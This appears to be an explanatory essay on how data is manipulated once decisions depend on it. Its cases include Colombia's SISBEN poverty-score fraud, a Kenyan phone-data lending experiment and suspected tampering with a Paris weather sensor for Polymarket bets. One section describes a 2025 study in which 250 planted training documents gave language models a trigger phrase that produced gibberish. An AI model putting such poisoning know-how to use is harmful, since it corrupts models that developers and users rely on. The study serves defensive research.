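A false message can move share prices much faster than months of careful wording. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, an American news agency, and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by about 143 points, or 1%, in roughly two minutes. The S&P 500, an index of about 500 companies, briefly lost around $136 billion. The agency and the White House denied the story, and prices recovered within minutes.

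The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported President Bashar al-Assad, claimed responsibility. The group seems more likely to have wanted publicity than profit, but anyone who knew of the plan could have made money from it. A $10 million bet on a falling market would have gained about $100,000 from a 1% drop if closed at the lowest point.

Many people blamed algorithms for the speed of the fall. Some trading programs did scan news and social media for words such as "explosion", but a person at a trading desk could also read a tweet and sell within two minutes. Other programs may have added to the fall without scanning any news. Some sell automatically when a price drops below a set level, and others stop offering to buy when the market becomes unstable, which leaves sellers with fewer buyers.

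Share prices alone can't separate these causes. An investigator would need records showing which person or program placed each order and why. The false tweet moved the market, but it is unknown how much of the fall came from software that had read it.

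## Poverty scoring in Colombia and a phone-data experiment in Kenya

False data can leave much clearer evidence in a welfare score with a fixed cutoff than in share prices, which move for many reasons. In Colombia, a single poverty score determined who could get subsidised health insurance, and economists later obtained the records behind millions of these scores.

### How household answers became a score

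The score came from SISBEN (Spanish for "system of beneficiary selection"). In the early 1990s the Colombian government wanted its social spending to reach the people who most needed it. Municipal workers went door to door in poorer neighbourhoods, asking about each family's home, members, schooling and income. A computer program then gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100.

SISBEN used about 24 questions on utilities, housing, education and demographics (including income). Each answer was worth a fixed number of points. SISBEN was a scoring formula, not a machine learning model, because it didn't learn from examples.

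An urban family with a score of 47 or less could receive the insurance. After 2002 the score also gave access to other programmes, such as housing improvements, food for the elderly and education subsidies. A family just above 47 was about as poor as one just below it but got no insurance, so a small change to its answers could bring it large benefits.

To guard against cheating, the national government wrote the questionnaire and supplied the scoring program. But each municipality scheduled its own interviews and processed the answers itself, so the local administration controlled both the data and the computer that scored it.

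### The jump at 47

Camacho and Conover found in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011) that when local officials received the poverty-scoring formula, a sharp drop in the number of people appeared exactly at the eligibility cutoff. The article's manuscript (Camacho and Conover, 2010) has fuller figures and covers about 18 million people in urban areas, roughly 40% of Colombia's population, whom municipalities interviewed between 1994 and 2003.

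Sometime after July 1997, officials learned the scoring formula from a presentation and a pamphlet. Before then, there was no clear jump in the number of people at the cutoff score of 47. From 1998, many more people scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the difference grew over the following years.

Such bunching is good evidence of manipulation because poverty changes gradually across a population. Suppose honest scoring would put 10,000 people at each score from 45 to 50. If officials move 3,000 people from each of the three scores above the cutoff and spread them evenly over the three below, each lower score has 13,000 people and each upper score has 7,000. An investigator can estimate how many people at the lower scores don't belong there, but can't tell which ones they are.

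Camacho and Conover tested several innocent explanations for the jump in the number of scores just below 47. They counted all of the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found that the formula did not produce the jump. A recession in 1999 made many Colombians poorer, but the household surveys of 1997 and 2003, in which nobody could gain a benefit by lying, gave a smooth curve. They also found no sign that municipalities had turned to poorer areas in later years in a way that could explain the jump.

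The records also contained many near-identical families. One municipality supposedly interviewed about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods in a single day and gave them all a score of 31. Their records listed the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data entry worker. Across the country, the researchers flagged about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in a 1993 national survey. Municipalities interviewed 91% of the flagged people after 1997.

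These duplicates matter because counting people just below the cutoff of 47 misses some of the cheating. Someone whose score falls from 60 to 31, for example, is too far below the cutoff to be included in that count.

Most people who cheated apparently changed the answers and let the program calculate the score. When Camacho and Conover ran the recorded answers through the formula, they usually got the recorded score, and the jump at 47 was still there. Four municipalities, however, had whole-number scores that the formula could not produce.

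In a "back of the envelope" calculation, Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003. That is about a third of the number who should have qualified according to the survey data. They put the cost at about 7% of the health and social security budget.

The estimate is rough, but the evidence of an effect is much stronger than in the chatbot cases. The score determined eligibility, so moving someone from 50 to 46 changed the decision, whether or not that person later enrolled. Some of these changes may not have done harm. People with a score of 47 had an income per family member of about 15% of the monthly minimum wage, so many people just above the cutoff were also poor. Camacho and Conover accept that lowering scores could have improved welfare if those people were in need. But if they got the insurance through political connections,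 the money probably did less good than it could have done for poorer people.

### What a mayor gained

Lies by individual families don't explain why the jump appeared just after officials received the formula, or how people in different neighbourhoods gave the same set of answers. Families did have a reason to lie, since a lower score could get them health insurance, and Camacho and Conover mention stories of people who hid their possessions or borrowed children for the interview. But interviewers could see the house and families had to show identity documents, which made lying harder.

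Local politicians could gain votes. Colombian mayors could not serve two terms in a row, but they could help a party colleague win and might later run for another office. After the interview, families also needed an identity card to enrol for the insurance, so officials could delay the card if they suspected a family would vote for their opponents.

Electioneering changed when the formula became available. In the early years, many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose sharply around mayoral elections, especially in 1997. Holding interviews just before an election was opportunistic but not necessarily corrupt. After 1998, the jump at 47 replaced those peaks.

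Camacho and Conover explain the change with a model in which a mayor can win votes either by holding interviews before the election or by lowering scores. Both become more attractive when the race is close, when office is worth more and when voters value the benefit more. These factors cancel out when one method is compared with the other, which leaves

cheating ÷ interviewing = (cost of interviewing ÷ cost of cheating) × (share of people above the cutoff ÷ share at or below it).

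Here cheating means the proportion of people above the cutoff whose scores the mayor lowers, and interviewing means the proportion of all interviews held before the election. In a hypothetical municipality, half the people are above the cutoff, interviewing has a cost of 5 and cheating has a cost of 10, so the ratio of cheating to interviewing is 0.5. If knowing the formula reduces the cost of cheating to 2, the ratio rises to 2.5. That reduction is plausible because an official who knows the formula can see which answers to change and can stop once the score reaches 47.

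The election results support this account. Camacho and Conover measured the jump during the six months before the mayoral elections of 1997, 2000 and 2003, the only period in which campaigning was legal. They measured competition by the winner's lead in the previous election, because cheating might have affected the current one. Where that lead was about 18 percentage points narrower, the jump was 0.18 standard deviations larger. They found no such link in the preceding six months or in the same months a year earlier, so something about the campaign season seems to matter.

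The effect is modest, and close races may differ from safe ones in other ways. There is weaker evidence that outside scrutiny helped, as the jump was slightly smaller in municipalities with more community organisations or higher newspaper circulation.

Neither a family whose score fell nor the mayor who expected its vote had any reason to complain. People who needed the money more lost out, and they could not see other families' answers.

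### Paying people to change how they use their phones

SISBEN's records show the result of cheating but not how readily people change their behaviour when a rule rewards them for doing so. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured this directly in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, through an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, Kenya.

Their app imitated the digital lenders that are common in Kenya, where 27% of adults had an outstanding digital loan in 2018. These lenders use machine learning to predict from phone use how likely an applicant is to repay. Some borrowers learn to exploit the lenders' rules. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a man who used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's rules and took $30,000 in a day.

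Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they paid people according to what the app predicted about them. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, including the number and timing of calls and texts, the apps they opened and the battery level, but not what they said or wrote. Everyone received a small base payment for taking part. In the later stages, total pay could reach 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about $10) a week.

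The experiment had three kinds of week. In control weeks, participants could use their phones as usual. In a second kind, the app rewarded a single behaviour, for example by paying 12 shillings for each incoming call. The researchers chose the behaviour and the amount at random so they could compare people who faced different incentives.

In the final stage, the app offered users up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for instance, high earners. Other versions rewarded people it classified as intelligent or skilled with technology. Some participants learned only which trait earned the reward. Others also saw the formula in everyday language and could move sliders to see what a given number of calls or texts would earn.

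### Texts are easier to fake than calls

Participants changed the behaviours that the app paid for. An extra US cent per text raised the number of texts by about 24.5 a week, whereas an extra cent for each person called during working hours raised the number called by only about 0.5. The individual estimates are imprecise, but a joint test of the rewarded behaviours puts the chance of seeing such changes at less than one in 1,000 if the payments had no effect.

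The researchers used these responses to estimate the cost of changing each behaviour, including effort and inconvenience as well as money. In their model, changing a behaviour by x actions costs ½cx², so each further action costs more than the last. Someone who earns b for each action keeps going until the cost of the next one reaches b, which happens after b ÷ c actions.

For texts, c is about 0.035, so paying a person one cent per text should lead to about 29 extra texts. The person earns 29 cents for effort worth about 14 cents. The table applies the same calculation to other behaviours.

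| Behaviour | Estimated c | Predicted extra actions for one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people outside the contact list | 1.93 | 0.5 |

Incoming calls were harder to change than outgoing ones because they depend on other people. More complicated measures, such as how much the number of texts varies from day to day, were harder still. People at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th.

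In the final stage, participants who didn't know the formula often guessed wrong about what it rewarded. The ordinary formula for income rewarded calls and penalised outgoing texts, but on average people who knew only the target made slightly fewer calls and sent more texts. Those who saw the formula did the opposite. Chance could explain each of these changes individually, but the pattern is clearer across all the targets. There, 38.5% of the estimated changes went in the direction the formula rewarded when it was hidden, compared with 75.4% when participants could see it.

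### A formula that expects manipulation

Standard methods choose a formula by finding which behaviours best predict the target in past data. Björkegren and colleagues used one called LASSO, which keeps only the more useful behaviours and shrinks their weights. LASSO doesn't account for how easily people can change those behaviours once money depends on them.

Their alternative uses the control weeks to measure how each participant normally uses a phone, and the weeks that rewarded a single behaviour to estimate how hard each behaviour is to change. A computer can then predict how participants would change their behaviour if they knew a given formula. The method chooses the formula that makes the smallest errors when applied to this predicted, manipulated data.

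Behaviours that are easy to change usually get less weight because they can distort scores more. If a formula gives a behaviour the weight b, and c measures how hard the behaviour is to change, people change it by b ÷ c. Each unit of change moves their score by b, so the total distortion is b² ÷ c, and halving the weight cuts the distortion to a quarter.

If everyone changed a behaviour by the same amount, the formula could subtract that amount from every score. It can't do this when some people manipulate twice as easily as others, because the score then partly measures their skill at manipulating it. But if high earners were also better at changing their phone use, the manipulation would help identify them, and the method might give more weight to a behaviour that is easy to change.

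For income, the new method cut the penalty for each text sent from about 0.4 cents to 0.1 cents. It dropped incoming texts, added a small penalty for evening texts, which are somewhat harder to change, and kept most of the weight on outgoing calls.

A simpler approach is to leave out every behaviour that people can easily change, but in the researchers' simulations this also removed useful information and sometimes made the predictions worse. Many companies keep their formula secret and retrain it as people's behaviour changes. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, repeated retraining did nearly as well as the new method after about four rounds but then got worse, because people changed their behaviour again to suit each new formula.

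### Accuracy with the formula secret and public

The researchers compared what the app paid each person with what it would have paid if it had known that person's true income, intelligence or other trait. The table gives the typical error in dollars across all the traits, using a measure that gives extra weight to large errors.

| Situation | Standard formula | Formula that expects manipulation |
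|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Reward offered, formula secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Reward offered, formula public | 4.64 | 4.13 |

When nobody has a reason to manipulate, the new formula's error is about 2% larger (top row), because it gives less weight to some behaviours that are good predictors. When participants could see the formula, its error was 11% smaller, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. When the formula was secret, its error was only 2% smaller, which could easily be chance. For income alone, the new formula also did better when participants could see it, but the sample was too small to be confident.

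Publishing the standard formula increased its error by 23%. The new formula, which anticipates manipulation, had an error when published that was 9.3% higher than that of the secret standard formula and about 11% higher than that of its own secret version. By either measure, anticipating manipulation removes more than half of the loss from publication, but not all of it.

These percentages depend on choices in the analysis. An earlier version of the study, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, revised in July 2023, put the losses at 17% and 6%. The 2025 figures also have wide margins of error, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its exact size.

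The choice of traits probably favoured the new method. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) say in the online appendix that they preferred traits for which the two methods produced clearly different formulas, and that these traits may be more sensitive to manipulation than randomly selected ones. A lender whose best predictors are already hard to fake would gain less from the new method.

Phone data also predicted most of these traits poorly. It explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, and an error of nearly $4 is large when the correct payment is between zero and $10. The researchers suggest this is largely because the participants were few and fairly similar, and were observed for only a short time. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people respond to a formula than of how well phone data predicts their traits.

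It may also make secrecy look safer than it is. Participants usually faced a hidden formula for a week at a time, and nobody who had seen the formula for a trait was later given a challenge on that trait with the formula hidden. Real borrowers can apply repeatedly and share what they learn, and the man with 30 SIM cards spent several months studying his lender.

Few lenders would run an experiment with more than 1,500 people to set their weights. As a cheaper substitute, the researchers asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the costs measured in the experiment, but in simulations a formula based on the guesses predicted income much better than the standard formula and intelligence about as well.

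### Who should know the formula

People judged by a score have good reasons to ask how it works. Eticas Foundation's *SISBEN welfare indexing leads to exclusionary outcomes* reports that Colombia's Constitutional Court has heard cases from people who said SISBEN had classified them wrongly and violated their right to equality. A family that can't see how its score was calculated will struggle to tell a typing error from an unfair rule. European data protection law requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems.

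Colombia's government changed the questionnaire for a second round of interviews, which began in 2003. It also kept the new formula secret and limited interviews before elections in certain municipalities. These changes made it harder for a clerk to aim for the cutoff, but they didn't stop all cheating. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Bottia and colleagues that documents manipulation by individuals under the new system.

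The earlier scandal is weak evidence against making the formula public, though it is often cited as a reason for secrecy. The government had given the formula to the officials who controlled the data, while few of the people they scored could check how those officials used it. Secrecy also makes cheating harder for outsiders to detect. Camacho and Conover needed the formula to recalculate millions of scores and find impossible ones.

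A government can give people much of what they need without publishing every weight in advance. It can show families their recorded answers, explain which ones counted most against them and let them correct mistakes. Families still couldn't judge whether the formula treats everyone fairly. An independent auditor or a court could examine the complete formula, but the public would have to trust their findings.

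The case for full publication is stronger when people produce the data through their own behaviour and the operator knows how hard that behaviour is to change. The operator can then estimate the loss in accuracy before publishing. In Kenya, the researchers' model predicted that replacing the secret standard formula with the new one and publishing it would increase the error by 9.8%, close to the 9.3% they observed. Whether that increase is acceptable depends on the decision. A lender might pass the cost on through higher interest rates, while a welfare agency would deny help to some people who need it and give it to others who don't.

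The Kenyan method would have done little to stop the cheating in Colombia. It works because some phone behaviours are much harder for users to change than others. An official at a keyboard can enter a dirt floor as easily as fewer years of school, so no set of weights would have prevented false scores. Separate staff could have revisited a random sample of homes and compared what they saw with the file. Even a daily count of interviews would have exposed the municipality that claimed to have completed records for 45,000 people in one day.

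## How the incentive grows with the stakes

In Colombia, the cheating grew as the poverty score gave access to more benefits, but officials had also learned the formula, so the two causes are hard to separate. A weather station in Paris is a simpler case. Météo-France, the national weather service, runs an automatic station at Charles de Gaulle Airport, and pilots and air traffic controllers use its readings. Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, used the same readings to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris, following a fixed rule rather than using AI. The bets gave people a new reason to want a wrong reading.

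### Two warm evenings in Paris

On the afternoon of 6 April 2026, the temperature at the airport averaged 18°C. The reading jumped to 22°C at about 7 p.m. and then fell back, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* gives the peak as 21°C and reports that an account less than a month old turned a $735 bet on it into nearly $14,000.

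It happened again nine days later. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the temperature reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and began to drop, then climbed from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while the humidity plunged. One trader, who later deleted the account, had staked $119 on the day's high not being 18°C and made a profit of $21,398. The odds implied that other traders gave the bet about one chance in 180 of winning. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) cites an analysis by the French firm Bubblemaps, which found that the stake was 20 times the trader's usual one and that no other station in the area recorded the spike.

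Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system. It told DL News that it had relied on physical findings at one of its instruments as well as the readings, which makes an accidental fault less likely. Online forum users suggested that someone might have used a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who had reported the anomaly, considered a portable heat source plausible because weather stations are designed "to measure the atmosphere, not to resist deliberate interference".

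The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from the French gambling regulator, ANJ. In July the regulator blocked access to Polymarket's website, although the site had been closed to bets from France since November 2024 (Boursorama, *La France bloque l'accès depuis son territoire au site de paris*, 2026). Polymarket said in July that it was in dialogue with the cybercrime unit, and on 21 August it announced a legal challenge to the block (Polymarket, 2026). There appear to be no public reports of an arrest or a charge. Nobody has publicly confirmed what caused the jumps, or shown that the winning bettors touched the sensor or knew someone who had.

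If someone did heat the sensor, the bets are the obvious motive. Insurance payouts already depended on these readings, since Hallali's firm certifies policies at the airport that pay out when the weather meets set conditions. But Polymarket's overseas exchange let anyone with cryptocurrency bet anonymously, whereas an insurer knows its customers.

*Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that trading on climate and weather at Kalshi, Polymarket's main competitor, had risen 500% in a year and was on pace for $1.1 billion annually. A cheat only has to control the thermometer, though the article's headline calls such markets "nearly impossible to insider trade" because people have so little control over the weather. A bigger market lets the cheat bet more before the odds move, while the cost of tampering stays the same. At the odds of 15 April, a stake of $1,190 would have made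 about $214,000 with the same hairdryer.

### Why higher stakes make data less informative

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives a general model of what happens to data when more depends on it. People in the model differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can improve on that action for show. An observer sees only the final result, which mixes the two.

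When the stakes are low, people who are good at gaming have little reason to do it. As the stakes rise, they use that skill more, so differences between people's results increasingly reflect who is good at gaming. The observer learns more about gaming ability and less about the natural action, which is usually what the observer wanted to know.

A simplified version shows how fast this can happen:

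observed data = true trait + stakes × gaming ability.

If the trait and gaming ability are independent and each has a variance of 1, the variance of the observed data is 1 + stakes², and the trait's share of that variance is 1 ÷ (1 + stakes²). The table also shows two invented loan applicants: Ana, who is reliable (trait 1) and has no gaming ability, and Ben, who has a trait of 0 and a gaming ability of 1.

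| Stakes | Share of variation due to the trait | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |

A lender correctly ranks Ana above Ben when the stakes are 0.5, can't tell them apart at 1, and prefers Ben at 3. Ana hasn't changed, and the lender's records are as complete as before.

The units are abstract, so stakes of 3 don't correspond to any particular sum of money, but the direction of the effect matches evidence from companies and mayors. American companies cut more negative words when they would soon need outside finance, and Colombian mayors' offices apparently altered more scores before close elections.

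Frankel and Kartik also point out that sharing the same data with more observers can leave the existing ones worse off. Suppose one lender uses a score, which creates stakes of 0.5, and the trait accounts for 80% of the variation in the score. If a landlord and an employer start using it too, and each adds another 0.5, the stakes rise to 1.5 and the trait's share falls to about 31%. The score is then much less useful to the lender.

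Pilots and controllers at Charles de Gaulle already relied on the station's data for take-offs, landings and the choice of runway. Hallali warned that a mistake in the data could be dangerous. No published account describes the false readings affecting a flight, but the bettors' gains didn't depend on whether they did.

### Giving the data less weight

A decision-maker can reduce the damage by relying less on data that people can manipulate. Frankel and Kartik (2020), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how much less. In this model

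observed data = true trait + m × weight × gaming ability,

where the weight is how strongly the decision responds to the data, and m reflects how easy the data are to manipulate. Cutting the weight gives people less reason to manipulate, so the data improve. It also means making less use of whatever information the data contain.

With m at 3, both variances at 1 and both averages at zero, the average squared error is (1 − weight)² + 9 × weight⁴. The table compares several weights.

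| Weight | Share of variation due to the trait | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

A decision-maker who takes the data at face value, giving them a weight of 1, makes an error nine times as large as one who ignores them and treats everyone as average. A weight of one third gives the smallest error. At that weight, half of the variation in the data comes from the trait, compared with a tenth at a weight of 1.

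That weight is hard to stick to. Once it is in force and people manipulate less, an analyst who studies the new records will find that a weight of 0.5 fits them better. If the decision-maker then raises the weight to 0.5, people manipulate more, and the error rises from 0.56 to 0.81. Refitting the weight every year doesn't help in this example, because if people adapt fully each time, the weight ends up swinging between about 0.13 and 0.87.

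A government agency or a dominant search engine may be able to commit to underusing its data. Competing lenders will find this harder, because a lender that ignores useful information loses good customers to one that uses it. Frankel and Kartik expect such a market to put too much weight on the data, and mention government policy or collusion between the firms as ways to reduce that weight.

Their advice assumes that everything people do to improve their data is gaming. If some of it is real effort, such as studying or paying debts on time, a low weight discourages that effort too, so the right weight is higher. The formula tested in Kenya applied much the same idea to each phone behaviour separately. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an early version of that study, lists other settings where researchers have documented gaming, including New York school exams, report cards for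 health providers and pollution monitoring in China.

### One source behind many decisions

The earlier condition for a single manipulation covered one decision. When several decisions depend on the same source, one change can influence them all. Manipulation then pays when

number of decisions × change in the probability of the wanted result × average value of that result > cost of the change + chance of being caught × penalty.

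The gain grows in proportion to the number of decisions. Terms on the right-hand side may also grow in proportion, depending on how the source works and who checks it.

For the supplier with inflated delivery records, falsification brought an expected gain of only 50 on a contract worth 500 and cost 85, so it wasn't profitable. If several buyers each offer such a contract and all read the same database of delivery records, the supplier still falsifies the records only once, for 60. If only the database's owner checks them, the chance of being caught stays at 5%. If only the buyers check, each with a 5% chance of catching the supplier, the chance that at least one succeeds rises with their number. In the last column, the supplier also pays the penalty of 500 to every buyer it deceived.

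| Buyers | Expected gain | Cost with one shared check | Cost if every buyer checks | Cost if every buyer checks and collects the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| 2 | 100 | 85 | 109 | 158 |
| 3 | 150 | 85 | 131 | 274 |
| 10 | 500 | 85 | 261 | 2,066 |

With one shared check, falsifying the records becomes profitable once there are two buyers. Separate checks only raise that threshold to three. Penalties that grow with the number of victims make the fraud unprofitable for any number of buyers, at least while the supplier can afford to pay them.

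Buyers may not check at all, because a buyer who does bears the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. If a thorough check costs 200 and false records cost each of ten buyers 50, the check is well worth it for the group but not for any one buyer. Each also has some reason to assume that the others have checked.

A shared AI model creates the same problem even when institutions collect their own data. Ten banks that license one credit model will tend to fall for the same trick, so an applicant who learns what the model rewards can use that knowledge at all ten. Similarly, drones running one recognition program may all misread the same tyres.

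Computer scientists call such dependence algorithmic monoculture. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in a 2021 model that it can be harmful even without manipulation. When several employers switch to the same hiring algorithm, their hires can get worse overall, even though the algorithm is more accurate than any one employer's judgement. Employers who judge separately make different mistakes, so a good candidate whom one overlooks may still be hired by another. The model also suggests why nobody may stop the shared dependence from developing, because each employer gains by adopting the better tool, whatever the others do.

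The rise in machine downloads of company reports and the size of Doubao's audience suggest that many decisions can now depend on a single source. An article that changes Doubao's answer to a common question can reach far more people than a bribed shop assistant could. But people may use a system without following its output, and a seller gains nothing from a shopper who ignores the recommendation.

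The output of one system can also become the input of another. Under the partnership that Gil describes, Kalshi will use The Weather Company's data to settle some bets, and the company will show Kalshi's live probabilities in its weather app. Someone who distorted those odds would also change what people read in the app. Rajiv Sethi, an economist who has studied prediction markets for decades, told NPR in *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026) that the odds in election markets could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. For instance, if supporters buy up bets on their candidate to win, the candidate may look stronger and attract donors.

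### What 250 documents can do

A common assumption was that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a language model's training data to poison it. If that were true, poisoning a model trained on 20 times as much text would take 20 times as many planted documents, so the largest models would be the best protected.

The experiment with 250 planted documents, which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in October 2025, contradicted this. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). The largest saw more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers added documents to this text that began normally, continued with an unusual trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. They wanted the models to answer normally until someone used the phrase.

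About 250 such documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not reliably enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the training text. The Pravda network publishes 250 articles in about 36 minutes.

The left-hand side of the condition for many decisions grows with a model's popularity, while the cost of planting a trigger may hardly grow at all. This is a reason for concern about widely used models, but the experiment was narrow. It showed that planted documents can make a model produce gibberish after a strange phrase, which users who never type the phrase won't notice. It did not show that planted documents can make a model produce false claims about the world, such as claims about Ukraine or a fitness wristband.

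Beliefs may also be harder to change. The planted documents had no competition because nothing else in the training text contained the trigger phrase, whereas a false claim about a well-known subject has to compete with thousands of accurate pages. Claims about obscure subjects have less competition and may be closer to the experiment, though nobody has shown that 250 articles would be enough for those either. The researchers didn't know whether the result would hold for much larger models or more complicated behaviour. They also put the documents directly into the training data, while a real attacker would have to get them past a developer's filters.

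### Why higher stakes don't always make data worse

Higher stakes also give people more reason to check the data. In Paris, amateur weather watchers and bettors examined the readings closely, partly because money depended on them. Hallali told Insurance Journal that he spotted the manipulation quickly because his firm certifies insurance there. More users can therefore mean more people looking for errors, provided some of them have other data to compare against.

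This scrutiny didn't prevent the second jump. Members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, noticed the first jump by about 9.30 that evening, according to Kennedy and colleagues, but a second one nine days later could still win someone money. Polymarket switched to a sensor at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, on 19 April, after both contracts had produced winners.

The cheats who get caught may also be the clumsy ones. A rise of 5°C in 12 minutes at a single station is easy to notice. On 15 April, a reading about one degree above the afternoon's high would probably have won the $119 bet, and far fewer people would have noticed it. Later manipulators may learn from publicity about large distortions to make smaller ones.

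Betting companies have also spent more on surveillance as the sums bet have grown. Polymarket's head of investigations, Shana Bautista, told NPR that she had a team of 16 and a system that combined betting records with social media, campaign finance and banking data. Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, the company had investigated dozens of election bets and, according to a person familiar with the work, had referred at least two to the federal regulator.

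Bautista said her team had always been able to at least potentially identify the people involved. This is the company's own account, and she declined to describe how the system decides whom to flag. The system was producing hundreds of alerts a day. If there were 300, each of the 16 would have about 19 to look into daily, even if they did nothing else. Kalshi has a system meant to stop campaign staff from betting on elections, and said in July that it had blocked dozens of them, but one campaign staff member showed NPR records of bets made despite it.

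Rival manipulators may partly cancel each other out. If two phone makers with equal products each plant 100 fake reviews, a chatbot that counts praise will still rank them equally. But this requires similar budgets and skill. If one plants 300 reviews and the other 100, the first ranks higher, and an honest third company ranks below both. Manipulators also don't always want opposite things. Every Colombian family near the cutoff wanted a lower score, so nobody was pushing scores up. And when two governments flood a subject with contradictory claims, a chatbot may report that the facts are disputed, which is all some propagandists want.

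Data therefore get worse as stakes rise only if the gain from manipulation grows faster than the effort and punishment that oppose it. The gain usually grows as soon as people start to rely on a source. Checks tend to come later, often after a scandal.

### Independent sources and audits

Using several independent sources mainly raises the cost of manipulation. If Polymarket had settled its bets on the middle reading from three Paris stations, a heat source at one of them would have changed little, and a cheat would have had to distort two at once. In the supplier's original case, with one contract worth 1,000, falsifying two sets of records instead of one would raise the cost from 60 to 120, which is more than the expected gain of 100. Polymarket's move to Le Bourget was a weaker remedy because the bets still depended on a single sensor.

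The protection disappears if the sources aren't independent. Suppose each of three sources has a 10% chance of being false. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least two are false is 2.8%. If two of them copy the third, it is 10%, the same as with one source, but the agreement makes the answer look safer. Israel's campaign sites and the Pravda network both offer chatbots this kind of false agreement. Someone has to find out where each source gets its information, which can be slow on the web.

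Manipulators may also turn to whatever data remain unprotected. In their work on college admissions, Alhanouti and colleagues found that a decision rule can change how hard the rule is to game. The college in their model anticipates this and accepts somewhat worse results in the first year to reduce gaming in the next. An operator that adds a second source should likewise consider which of its other data will then become the easiest to falsify.

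Audits raise the chance of being caught. They work best when the auditor chooses cases at random and checks the records against evidence from outside the file, such as a visit to the warehouse. Confirming items one by one still misses biased data.

Audits alone may also be too weak when the stakes are high. With the original contract worth 1,000, the supplier's fraud stops being profitable once the chance of detection passes 8%. If the contract is worth 10,000, the expected gain is 1,000. Cheating would cost the supplier only 60 plus the penalty of 500, so it would profit even if it were certain to be caught. The auditor needs either a larger penalty or the power to cancel the contract, which takes away the gain. Cancellation is hard when the result is a missile strike or a finished election, and a betting site may have paid the winners before anyone examines the sensor.

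### Human review and liability

Human review is meant to make altered data less likely to produce the wanted result. Suppose a reviewer rejects 40% of the awards that the false delivery records would have won. The records then raise the probability of winning by 6 percentage points instead of 10, and the expected gain falls from 100 to 60, which is less than the cost of 85. But for a contract worth 10,000, the reviewer would have to reject more than 91% of these awards to make the fraud unprofitable.

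The reviewer needs time to do this, as well as information that the manipulator hasn't touched. Someone who sees only the recommendation and the same false records will usually approve it. American forces were already preparing to board the Chinese ship when officials looked closely at the report containing the chatbot's error. An institution that buys AI to make decisions faster is also unlikely to give reviewers enough time, and the pressure grows with the number of decisions.

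Review also creates a risk, because the reviewer can be the manipulator. The officials in Colombia and the KGB officers in London had authority over what went into the system. Adding another official with the same superiors to please would not have reduced the distortion much.

Liability raises the penalty, and can raise it further as the stakes grow. With a 5% chance of detection and a contract worth 10,000, the supplier's penalty would have to exceed 18,800 to remove the profit. A court that awards damages to everyone the supplier deceived may reach that figure. A flat fine, like the 50,000 yuan that Chinese regulators imposed on marketing firms for false claims, deters less as the business grows.

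But a penalty deters only people a court can identify and reach. The suspicious Paris bets took place on an exchange that NPR describes as unregulated and based overseas. If someone did heat the sensor, that person may not have placed the bets. Courts mostly can't reach foreign governments, and a small company can go bankrupt before it pays. The victim may also struggle to prove that the altered data changed the decision, especially with a chatbot that gives a different answer each time.

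A legislature can instead make the institutions that operate AI systems liable for harm from data they failed to check. This gives a bank or an agency a reason to pay for audits and second sources, which makes manipulation harder. Liability works less well if an institution can meet its duty with paperwork rather than real checks, or if several institutions share one supplier's data and each can say that checking was the supplier's job.
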